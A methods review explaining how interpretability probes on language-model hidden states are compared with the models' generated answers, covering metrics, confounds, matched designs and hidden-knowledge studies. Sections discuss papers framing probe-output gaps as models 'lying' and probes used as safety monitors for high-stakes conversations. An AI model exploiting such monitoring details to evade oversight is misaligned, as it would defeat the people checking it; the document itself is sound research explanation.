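# Comparing interpretability probes with model generations: confounds and matched designs

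## What a probe measures and what a generated answer measures

Researchers can study how a language model handles a question in two broad ways. They can ask the model the question and read the text it produces, called a generation. Or they can record the numbers the model computes in producing that text and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from them. Most testing of AI systems relies on generations, while probes are a standard tool of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

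Probes and generated answers often disagree. A model may write that a false statement is true while a probe on the same model labels the statement false. Since about 2022, several papers have taken such disagreement as evidence that models hold knowledge they do not express. To judge such claims, we need to know what each method measured, starting with how a model gets from a question to an answer.

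### From a question to a reply

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave language models a numbered list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The prompt ended with "Answer with exactly one word: YES or NO." In half of the 1,200 trials, the conclusion was valid. In the other half, it differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, usually a flipped negation.

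A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position using the vectors at earlier positions, so the vector at the last token of the prompt can also carry information about the premises. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) studies two models, each with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

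The model converts its final-layer hidden state into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. In an invented example, the logits after the final prompt token are 14.2 for YES, 11.2 for NO and 14.5 for "The". The logit margin, YES minus NO, is 3.0. Between those two tokens alone, YES gets about 95% of the probability.

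Decoding turns the model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, which here is "The", so the reply opens with neither YES nor NO. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Both methods then add the chosen token to the prompt and run the model again to get the next one.

Ordinary decoding never revises earlier tokens, so a common early word can more or less commit the model to a falsehood. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a sentence that starts "Pluto is the smallest". Few true endings remain at that point, and GPT-4 finished the sentence by falsely calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, note that token-by-token choices can also lead to a wrong answer even when the model assigns a higher probability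 to a correct answer as a whole.

### Four places to read the answer

A researcher can stop at four points along this path.

| Reading point | What the researcher gets | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | A vector, which a probe must turn into an answer | The model's weights, or a service that exposes activations |
| Output probabilities | A graded score, such as the logit margin | The weights, or an interface that returns token probabilities |
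| Forced choice | YES or NO, whichever has the higher probability | The probabilities of both answer tokens, or a decoder limited to them |
| Free text | Whatever the model writes, which someone must then interpret | The ability to send a prompt |

Forced choice and free text can give different results. In the invented example, forced choice gives YES, while the free text begins with "The". Villuri and colleagues found such a difference in the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. With the same weights and questions, its accuracy was 94.3% under forced choice and 84.8% in free text, where 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither answer word.

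### The linear probe

A linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is a hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and p is the probe's estimate that the label is "true" (or "valid", or whatever the researcher chose). The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1. With a toy hidden state of (2, −1, 0.5), weights of (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5, the sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, and p is about 0.65.

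To train the probe, the researcher runs the model on labelled items, stores the hidden state at one layer and one token position, and adjusts w and b so that p is high for true items and low for false ones. The model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then judges the probe by its score on items held out from training.

What "held out" means needs some care. The problems that Villuri and colleagues used came from 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. A random split would have put the same structure on both sides, and a probe could have scored well by recognising it. So they trained on 29 structures, tested on the thirtieth, and rotated through all 30. They also chose the layer using the training structures alone, since picking the best of many layers on the test items inflates the result. Azaria and Mitchell held out whole topics: the probe that they tested on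 statements about cities had trained on inventions, animals, companies and so on. (Their probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it was not linear.)

A forced choice has nearly the same form as a linear probe, because the logit margin is also a weighted sum of a hidden state, the final one. The margin's weights come from the model's vocabulary matrix, and its cut-off is fixed at zero, whether or not that suits the items. With a probe, the weights and cut-off are fitted to labelled examples, and the researcher can usually choose the layer as well.

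### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy and AUC can support opposite conclusions about the same scores because only accuracy depends on that cut-off. Accuracy is the share of items whose scores fall on the correct side of the cut-off. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

Take six conclusions, three valid and three invalid, with these logit margins:

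| Conclusion | Margin | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 4.0 | YES |
| Valid | 3.6 | YES |
| Valid | 3.1 | YES |
| Invalid | 2.7 | YES |
| Invalid | 2.2 | YES |
| Invalid | 1.5 | YES |

Every margin is above zero, so the model answers YES to all six items and gets three right. Its accuracy is 50%, which is chance. But in all nine pairings of a valid item with an invalid one, the valid item has the larger margin, so AUC is 1.0. Moving the threshold from 0 to 2.9 would make all six answers correct. If the first invalid item had a margin of 3.3, one of the nine pairs would be out of order and AUC would fall to 0.89, but accuracy at a threshold of 0 would still be 50%.

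The smallest model that Villuri and colleagues tested, Qwen3-0.6B, produced results much like those in this table. It answered YES on all 1,200 trials, for an accuracy of exactly 50%, while its logit margins had an AUC of 0.887. A linear probe on its hidden states reached an AUC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%. The probe therefore beat the model's answers by about 40 points in accuracy, but it beat the logit margins by less than 0.08 in AUC. Comparing the probe's AUC of 0.964 with the model's accuracy of 0.500 overstates the gap because it mixes the two metrics.

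Probes can have badly placed thresholds too. When Azaria and Mitchell applied their probe to 245 statements that OPT-6.7B had written itself, the last-layer version had an AUC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 0.62. They then used 30% of the statements to choose a new threshold, about 0.87 instead of 0.5, and accuracy on the rest rose to 0.71.

### Decodable does not mean used

If a probe does well on held-out items under a fair metric, a classifier of that kind can extract the label from the hidden states, but the model may not use that information when it writes its answer. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) attributes this problem to the method, since the researcher trains the probe separately from the model and nothing in the procedure links the probe's prediction to the model's output.

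Hidden states carry a lot of information about the input, much of it incidental. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the hidden states. Showing that a model uses such information requires intervening on the hidden states, for example by removing the information and checking whether the output changes.

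A failed probe is also weak evidence. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) warn in *Cognitive Dissonance* that a model may use a feature even when a probe fails to find it. The information may be at another layer or token, or in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick up, or the probe may have had too few examples. Layer choice alone can make a probe fail. In Qwen3-0.6B, Villuri and colleagues found that the AUC of probes for validity stayed between 0.50 and 0.60 through layer 4 and reached about 0.95 by layer 16, so someone who had probed only the early layers would have reported that the model computes nothing about validity.

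### Control tasks and selectivity

A successful probe may also have solved the task itself, rather than read out an answer the model had computed. The prompt in the logic task contains everything needed to decide whether the conclusion follows, so a powerful enough classifier could in principle solve the problem from any hidden state that preserves the prompt. Hewitt and Liang (2019) make the general point in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses no information, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

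Their remedy is a control task, which they built for part-of-speech tagging, the labelling of words as nouns, verbs and so on. They gave each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "walk" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. These tags have no linguistic content, so a probe can only score well by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

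Hewitt and Liang ran this on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same network, cut from 1,000 hidden units to 10 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real tags. The results on random tags show that the large network could memorise almost any tags it was trained on, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones. Cutting it to ten hidden units lowered its accuracy on the real task by a tenth of a point, so nearly all of that capacity was unnecessary.

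Pimentel and colleagues criticise selectivity in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) because the control task barely resembles language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, and the best possible solver only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probing method that scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity attributes success on random tags to the probe alone, but a representation that makes word identity easy to recover also contributes.

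Control tasks have a more practical limit for anyone who probes for truth or validity. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build one for whole sentences. Words recur between training and test data, so memorising their random tags can still help a probe at test time. Statements mostly do not recur, so when their labels are randomly shuffled, any probe's held-out accuracy should be at chance, and the informative figure is how well the probe fits its training data. Azaria and Mitchell ran this check, and their probe reached 86.4% training accuracy with the real labels and 62.5% with shuffled ones. This suggests that the probe could memorise only to a limited extent, but it does not show which feature of the statements the probe had picked up.

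### How disagreement came to mean unspoken knowledge

Most early probing studies had no generated answers to compare with their probe results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, reports that this work flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether properties such as syntactic categories or sentence length could be recovered from a layer's activations.

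In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find what models know, "distinct from what they say". Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, uses no truth labels. It writes each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer, and fits a linear probe so that the probabilities it assigns to the two versions add up to about 1 and are not both 0.5. The probe averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models, against 62.8% for the models' own answers. When the researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, the output accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall.

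The result is appealing, and the misleading-prompt experiment is its best part, but the reported gap between probe and output accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Burns and colleagues also shifted the threshold on the models' outputs so that the two answers came out equally often. This alone raised output accuracy to 67.2%, closing just over half of the gap. It is also unclear what the probe found. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the method picks out a prominent difference between the paired statements, which need not be knowledge.

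Azaria and Mitchell made the stronger claim, that language models lie, in their paper's title. Their probes averaged 71% to 83% accuracy at classifying statements as true or false, while few-shot prompting, which places a few solved examples in the prompt, reached at most 56%. In late 2023, Liu and colleagues wrote that such disagreements between probes and generated answers had led some researchers to conclude that language models "lie". Gekhman and colleagues later formally defined the milder claim that models have hidden knowledge.

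A probe result and a generation result can differ in four ways besides the method itself: the model, the prompt, the target and the labelled examples provided. Azaria and Mitchell's comparison varies at least three of these. The probe's 83% comes from LLaMA 2, while the prompted model's 56% comes from OPT-6.7B, for which the best probe averaged 71%. The probe worked from the statement alone, but the prompted model saw the statement after several others. The probe was trained on more than 4,600 labelled statements, and the prompt included three or five. Both methods had the same target, the truth of the statement, but targets can differ in other comparisons. For example, a probe that predicts whether the model's own answer is correct has a different target from a model that answers the question.

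## Deciding whether two results can be compared

Whether a mismatch matters depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw, so the first step is to write down that conclusion. The change of model in Azaria and Mitchell's comparison undermines any claim about either model's knowledge, but it would be acceptable if the goal were only to compare two lie detectors.

Comparisons of probes with model outputs mostly serve one of four claims:

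| Claim | What must be the same | What may differ | What the probe must beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model encodes more than it says | Model, prompt, items, target, metric and labelled help | Only the way of reading the model | The best score anyone can compute from the model's output probabilities |
| A probe is a better monitor than a prompted model | Test inputs, labels and false-alarm rate, with all costs counted | Model, prompt and training data | The best monitor available for the money |
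| A probe predicts what the model will say | Model, prompt and decoding method, with the model's own later answer as the label | Whether the answer is true | A prediction made from the question text alone |
| The gap changes with model size | Everything in the first row, at every size, plus the model family and probe recipe | The number of parameters | The same output score at every size |

### What the model encodes

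The claim that a model encodes more than its outputs show is about one set of weights, so both scores have to come from those weights. The logic test by Villuri and colleagues nearly meets the requirements. They took the probe's score and the logit margin from the same model on the same trials, used both to predict validity, and compared their AUCs. The one remaining mismatch is that they fitted the probe to labelled trials but did not fit the margin.

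Some researchers also want to claim that the knowledge is private to the model. This requires another comparison, because a classifier without access to the model's activations might do just as well. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) reports the AUC of the model's own probe minus that of the best external probe, both as a raw difference and as a share of the gap between the external probe's AUC and a perfect 1.0. If the external probe scores 0.80 and the model's own probe scores 0.85, the difference is 0.05, or a quarter of the 0.20 gap.

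### Ranking monitors

A monitor is a system that flags worrying inputs or outputs while a model is in use. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to flag conversations in which a bad outcome could do serious harm. They compared these probes with monitors made by prompting or fine-tuning Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

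This comparison can use two different models because it ranks whole systems. A company choosing a monitor wants to know how many dangerous conversations each one catches, how many false alarms it raises and what it costs. The company can choose without knowing whether the winner did well because of its activations, training data or size.

A comparison of compute has to include everything each method needs to run. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes reduce compute about a millionfold, but they assume that Llama-3.3-70B is already answering the user, so getting its activations takes no extra compute. Someone who had to run a 70-billion-parameter model just to feed the probe would save very little.

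The best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%, at a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. The probe had a higher AUC than some smaller prompted models, such as Llama-3.1-8B, from the start, but it overtook the prompted Llama-3.3-70B only after the researchers added training examples from the evaluation datasets. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes outperformed prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing 8% of cases on to Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced errors further, although the error bars are wide.

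None of this shows whether Llama-3.3-70B's activations contain information about the stakes of a conversation that its answers leave out. One pairing in the study by McKenzie and colleagues does bear on that question, because Llama-3.3-70B was also one of the prompted monitors. The prompted model had a higher AUC than the probe trained on its own activations until the probe got the extra labeled examples. For this task, then, the same-model pairing gives no sign of such information before the extra labels are added.

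A comparison between monitors can also depend on how many labels each one uses. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) studies models that pick the better of two answers. It compares a probe against corrections to the judge's output, using the same number of human labels for each. The probe did better only where something like the position or length of an answer could mislead the judge. In cases without such a confound, the probe did no better than the corrections, or did worse.

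### Predicting the model's answer

A probe that predicts what a model will say has a different target from a probe that predicts what is true. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A perfect probe of each kind would give the same answers on those 80 questions and opposite answers on the other 20. The two kinds of probe are therefore hard to distinguish on a test where the model makes few errors.

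*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a probe with the right kind of label, the model's own final answer. The probe reads the hidden state at the last token before the model starts its written reasoning. To build the probe, the researchers average the hidden states from examples where the model ended up answering yes, do the same for no, and subtract one average from the other. A new example scores highly if its hidden state points in the resulting direction. The researchers also shuffle which option letter stands for yes, so the probe has to predict the answer rather than the letter.

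A probe that passes this test may still not have detected a decision. The hidden state could encode the model's final answer or only the words it is about to write, and near the end of the reasoning these are often the same. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) tries to distinguish the two at the positions where researchers usually report answer probes.

### Comparing gaps across sizes

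A claim about size compares one gap with another, so it needs a matched comparison at every size. Villuri and colleagues provide three:

| Qwen3 model | Probe AUC | Logit-margin AUC | Gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.964 | 0.887 | 0.076 | 0.057 to 0.096 |
| 4B | 0.989 | 0.979 | 0.010 | 0.001 to 0.019 |
| 8B | 0.989 | 0.980 | 0.008 | 0.000 to 0.019 |

The gap clearly shrinks between 0.6B and 4B, but the last two rows are too close to separate. Both scores in those rows are also near the maximum of 1.0, which leaves little room for a gap. The researchers read the smallest model at the answer token and the two larger ones at the last token of the input, so the change of position could explain some of the drop in the gap.

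The choice of output score matters even more for the trend. Free-text accuracy was 50.0%, 93.2% and 84.8% at the three sizes. When measured against free text, the gap appears to shrink and then grow again.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, make a related claim without using a probe. They switched reasoning on and off in the same models and checked how often at least one of up to 100 sampled answers was correct. Less capable models such as Qwen3-32B gained more from reasoning, and the researchers infer that these models have more hidden knowledge. That inference is shaky because it rests on relative gains, which favour low starting points. A rise of ten percentage points is a 100% gain for a model that starts at 10%, but a 17% gain for one that starts at 60%. The three models also come from two families, Gemini and Qwen, so they differ in more than capability.

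### The link between a measurement and a capacity

Researchers cannot directly observe whether a model knows a fact, so they measure something else, such as a written answer or a probe's score, and assume that it tracks knowledge. Cognitive scientists face the same problem when they compare language models with people, and they call this kind of assumption a linking hypothesis. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) warns that a strong fit between model outputs and human behaviour may weaken or vanish under a different linking hypothesis. The same caution applies when researchers infer knowledge from model measurements, so a result depends on the linking hypothesis as well as the model.

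In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only written answers. They counted a fact as encoded if the model usually reproduced it in at least one of two tasks that supplied the original surrounding text, and as known if the model usually answered all four ordinary questions about it correctly. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not recall 25–33%.

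Part of that difference could come from the two standards. Suppose a model passed each task of either kind 90% of the time, independently. It would pass at least one of two tasks 99% of the time, but all four questions only 66% of the time. Tasks about the same fact are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect, but it shows that a gap can appear even when all the tasks are equally hard.

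### A common yardstick

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al.) avoids this problem by using the same definition of knowledge for both measurements. A model knows a fact to the extent that a score derived from the model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. The measurements differ only in what the score may use. An external score may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal score may also use its hidden states.

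For one question, the measure is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

The full definition averages K over every way of phrasing the question. A stricter version, K*, is 1 if K is 1, and 0 otherwise. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if the average K of an internal score exceeds the average K of every external score by a set margin.

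Gekhman and colleagues give a real example from Gemma 2 9B, which they asked which company produced the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. There were six candidate answers, two correct and four incorrect, which makes eight pairs:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of the answer | Same, adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
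| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8 = 0.375** | **2/8 = 0.25** | **5/8 = 0.625** | **8/8 = 1** |

The first score is the probability that the model would write the answer. "Volvo" scores higher than three of the four incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" scores higher than none, so K is 3/8. Adjusting for length raises "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which lowers K to 2/8. For P(True), the researchers show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the probability of the option that means "correct". With this score, "Volvo Buses" ranks above three incorrect answers and "Volvo" ranks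 above two, so K is 5/8. "Volvo Buses" also ties with "BMW Group", which K counts as a failure. An ordinary AUC would count the tie as half a success, giving 5.5/8.

The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but all of its scores are below 0.5, so with the usual cut-off it would have classified both correct answers as incorrect. Like AUC, K does not depend on the cut-off, so a badly placed cut-off cannot create a gap in K.

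K is stricter than an AUC pooled over a whole dataset because it compares only answers to the same question. For example, an easy question might have three correct candidates and one incorrect one, and a hard question the reverse. A score that gives 0.9 to every answer to the easy question and 0.1 to every answer to the hard one separates the two questions, but not the correct and incorrect answers within each. Its pooled AUC is still 0.75, while its K is 0 on both questions because every pair is tied.

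### What Inside-Out found

Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. These answers are hard to guess and usually unambiguous. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model being tested, had another language model mark them against the reference answer, and added the reference answer if it was not among them.

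The linear probe had a higher average K than all three external scores in each of the 12 combinations of model and question type. Its lead over the best external score averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These percentages are relative, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 counts as 40%. Llama and Gemma are almost the same size, so size probably doesn't explain why the probe's lead differed between them.

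P(True) was the best external score every time, and it did especially well for Llama. Without it, the reported gap for Llama would have been much larger. The size of a gap in K therefore depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched for a good external score.

In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 samples. The figure falls to 7.2% if we count only questions where no other correct wording appeared either and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Luck probably explains little of this. A random score would put the right answer first one time in 11 if there were ten incorrect candidates, but the spouse questions averaged at least 200 distinct candidates.

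The practical gain was smaller. The models' greedy answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. Adding the reference answer to the candidates raised the probe's result to 32.0%, but that requires already knowing the answer. The paper gives no figure for choosing by P(True), which would have been the most informative comparison.

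### Testing Inside-Out by its own definition

*Inside-Out* meets most of the requirements for the first claim. The model, questions, candidate answers, target and metric are the same on both sides. One good internal score is enough, but the definition requires the probe to beat every external score. *Inside-Out* tests three external scores, so an untested one could overturn the result.

The researchers used one phrasing of each question, although the definition averages over all phrasings, and they did not try to optimise the wording of their question-answering prompt. For P(True), they also had the model reply "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. Villuri and colleagues found that letters can be poor labels. When they replaced words with arbitrary letters, the logit margins of Qwen3-4B ranked the answers almost perfectly backwards in one arrangement. A version of P(True) with "yes" and "no"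 might rank answers better and would be easy to try.

(Villuri and colleagues describe the logit-margin baseline as a step that earlier work left open. P(True) comes very close to one, though. Gekhman and colleagues computed it from the two answer tokens alone, so it puts candidates in the same order as the margin between those tokens.)

We could also let the model reason before asking it whether an answer is correct, and the resulting score would still use only the model's outputs. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models encoded but could not directly recall, and they suggest that some apparently hidden knowledge may just need the right prompt or context. Even meaningless text helped in *Thinking to Recall*, where replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, raised its accuracy on one set of factual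 questions from 20.6% to 26.2%. Neither paper tested the three models from *Inside-Out*, so we don't know how much of the original gap would remain.

The probe also had labelled data that the external scores lacked. It learned from about 2,000 labelled questions, and the researchers used nearly 200 more to choose its layer. This is a problem under the definition itself, because a classifier trained on the same 2,000 questions to combine the three external scores would also count as an external score. Nobody has built that classifier, so we don't know whether the probe would beat it.

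No study can try every external score, so none can fully prove hidden knowledge in this sense. *Inside-Out* does show that a trained linear probe ranks answers better than three common, untrained output scores in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. That is good evidence that the hidden states contain useful information those scores miss. The 40% figure is much less secure, because a better external score would reduce it and a better probe would increase it.

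### What unmatched results can support

If two results fail the requirements for a claim, each can still be valid on its own. Suppose a probe on model A classifies statements with 85% accuracy, and model B answers questions about them with 60% accuracy. With suitable controls, the first result shows that a linear classifier can extract truth labels from A's hidden states. The second shows how B responds to a particular prompt. Either could refute a claim that something is absent. For example, the probe result could refute the claim that A's hidden states carry no linearly readable information about truth.

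The 25-point difference has no such meaning. If A's own answers would have been 80% accurate under matched conditions, the real gap is 5 points, and if they would have been 90% accurate, the probe did worse than asking A. Both possibilities fit the published numbers, so we can't tell from the difference which method was more accurate.

The same restraint applies to results from different studies of hidden knowledge. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of certain facts, and the probe in *Inside-Out* had a 40% lead. These figures don't show that reasoning closes the gap, because the first is a share of facts, the second is a relative difference in ranking scores, and they come from different models. Testing this would require adding a reasoning-based score to the external scores in *Inside-Out* and running the comparison again.

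## Using the same model on both sides

Models A and B have different names, so the mismatch is easy to see. A mismatch is often harder to see, because two copies of a model can share a name and still differ in their weights, their arithmetic or the text they receive.

### What counts as the same model

| Property | How the two sides can come to differ |
|---|---|
| Size | The 70-billion-parameter version doesn't fit on the available hardware, so the researcher probes the 8-billion one |
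| Family | The probe reads Llama and the text comes from GPT |
| Checkpoint | The provider updates the hosted model, while the downloaded weights stay as they were |
| Base or chat version | The probe reads the model as it was before chat training, and the text comes from the version after it |
| Quantisation | The probe reads a copy with compressed weights, which take up fewer bits each |
| Numerical precision | One side calculates with 32-bit numbers and the other with 16-bit numbers |
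| Hosting | The service adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, that the local copy never sees |

The checkpoint matters because hidden states keep changing during training. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), probe accuracy rose over 14 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and ended at 2.3 times chance. (The code behind those probes isn't public, so outsiders can't check how the researchers chose the layer.)

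Chat training can change what a model will write. *Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025) suggests that training a model to make fewer false claims may also make it less likely to guess. Comparing a base model's hidden states with the chat version's text would mix the effect of chat training with the effect of using a probe instead of generated text.

Most mismatches arise because users can get text but not hidden states from most of the strongest models. Buckmann and colleagues knew of no leading closed provider that gives access to hidden states. Researchers who want both a probe and the best available text can therefore end up probing a small open model and generating text with a large closed one.

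### Filling in the missing cells

In a hypothetical study of this kind, a probe on a small open model gets 78% of questions right, a large model's written answers get 70%, and the paper reports that probing beats asking by 8 points. To find out what the method contributed, we also need the accuracy of the small model's written answers and of a probe on the large model. Suppose these are 55% and 80%, respectively.

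| Invented figures | Written answers | Probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 55% | 78% | 23 points |
| Large model | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Gain from size | 15 points | 2 points | |

The published comparison sets the small model's probe against the large model's text, so its 8-point gap is the effect of the method minus the effect of size. The small model's probe beats its own text by 23 points, but the large model's text scores 15 points higher than the small model's. Comparing the large model's probe with the small model's text would give a gap of 25 points. Within each model, the gap between probe and text is more than 8 points and less than 25.

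Size and method also interact here, since the probe's advantage is 13 points larger in the small model. The average advantage of 16.5 points is therefore wrong for both models. A claim about only one model needs just one extra cell in the design.

### Why probe scores are hard to compare across sizes

Even with all four cells, the 78% and the 80% may not be comparable. Larger models usually have wider hidden states, and a linear probe has one weight per hidden-state entry, so the probe on the larger model can fit its training labels more easily.

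Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how much freedom a linear classifier has. Take N points and consider every possible way of labelling them yes or no. If the points have no special alignments, the share of labellings that a linear probe of width d can fit perfectly is

share = probability of at most d heads in N − 1 fair coin tosses

When N is no larger than the width, the tosses can't produce more than d heads, so the probe can fit every labelling, even a meaningless one. The share of labellings it can fit stays close to 1 until N approaches twice the width, then falls quickly to almost 0.

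With 1,200 items, a probe of width 4,096 can fit every labelling. At width 1,024 there are more items than weights, but the probe can still fit nearly all of them. The 1,199 tosses produce about 600 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 17, so getting more than 1,024 would be a result 24 standard deviations above the average. The two widths separate only when there are more items:

| Training items | Labellings fitted at width 1,024 | Labellings fitted at width 4,096 |
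|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | Almost all | All |
| 3,000 | Almost none | All |
| 10,000 | Almost none | Almost none |

Real hidden states have special alignments, so these shares are only a guide. But we can learn nothing from a perfect fit to 1,200 training items at either width.

Testing a probe on held-out items prevents memorised labels from raising its score, and regularisation, a penalty on large weights, makes memorising harder. These ordinary precautions limit the harm but don't guarantee a fair comparison, because a probe that has memorised quirks of its training items does worse on new ones, and this effect may be larger at one width than another.

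This happened to Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*. They trained probes on 15,090 labelled responses to detect claims that a set of source passages did not support. For three sizes of Qwen2.5, the held-out AUCs were:

| Qwen2.5 model | Width | All entries, default regularisation | Projected to 512 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 2,048 | 0.851 | 0.879 |
| 7B | 3,584 | 0.810 | 0.884 |
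| 14B | 5,120 | 0.801 | 0.894 |

The apparent decline in probe performance with model size came from the default regularisation, which makes the largest model look worst. That model's probe had nearly memorised its training items, with an AUC of 0.9995 on them. Projecting the hidden states onto the 512 directions along which they vary most reverses the order of the models. Keeping every entry of the hidden states and tuning the regularisation strength worked slightly better still, with AUCs of 0.886 to 0.900 across four models.

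*Optimal Representation Size* (2026) also supports projection. In two small Pythia models, choosing how many dimensions to keep worked at least as well as using all of them, and the best number was lower when the labels were noisier.

Held-out tests don't rule out every effect of width. According to *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), a linear probe can recover almost any smooth function of the input from a wide enough set of random nonlinear features. A larger model might therefore get a better probe score only because the probe has more features to combine. Probing a copy of each model with random weights would help show how much width alone contributes.

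The number of labels matters too. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 base models with between 32 and a million labels each. One task was to tell true statements from false ones that differed only in the answer. They found that

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × D₀ / (D₀ + D)

where error is 1 minus AUC, the floor is the lowest error that the model allows, D is the number of labels, and D₀ is the number needed to get halfway from chance to the floor. If we put their values for the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models into the formula, we get:

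| Qwen2.5 model | D₀ | AUC with 1,000 labels (calculated) | AUC with a million labels (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 8,200 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 72B | 240 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

With 1,000 labels, the probe on the small model is barely above chance, and someone might conclude that the model encodes almost nothing about truth. A million labels show otherwise, and reduce the difference between the sizes from 0.32 to 0.12. Giving each probe the same number of labels therefore doesn't make the comparison fair. The larger models also needed fewer labels even though their probes had more weights, so extra width isn't always a handicap. (These probes read every layer and token. Probes on a single token follow a somewhat different curve.)

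Trends with size are even harder to interpret when the models come from different families. Wu and Wei found that doubling a model's size cut probe error by 24% in the Qwen3.5 family but only 7% in Ministral-3. The same problem arises in genomics. In *GENEB*, Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov (2026) ran the same kind of probe on 40 models of DNA sequences. Larger models scored higher overall, but in 25 cases a model beat another at least five times its size. Cutting the probes' training data to ten examples per class lowered some scores by 35% and others by 65%, so the ranking also depended on how much data the probes had. To isolate the effect of the models' own training data, Ledneva and colleagues compared only models with the same architecture and tokenisation and with sizes within a factor of two.

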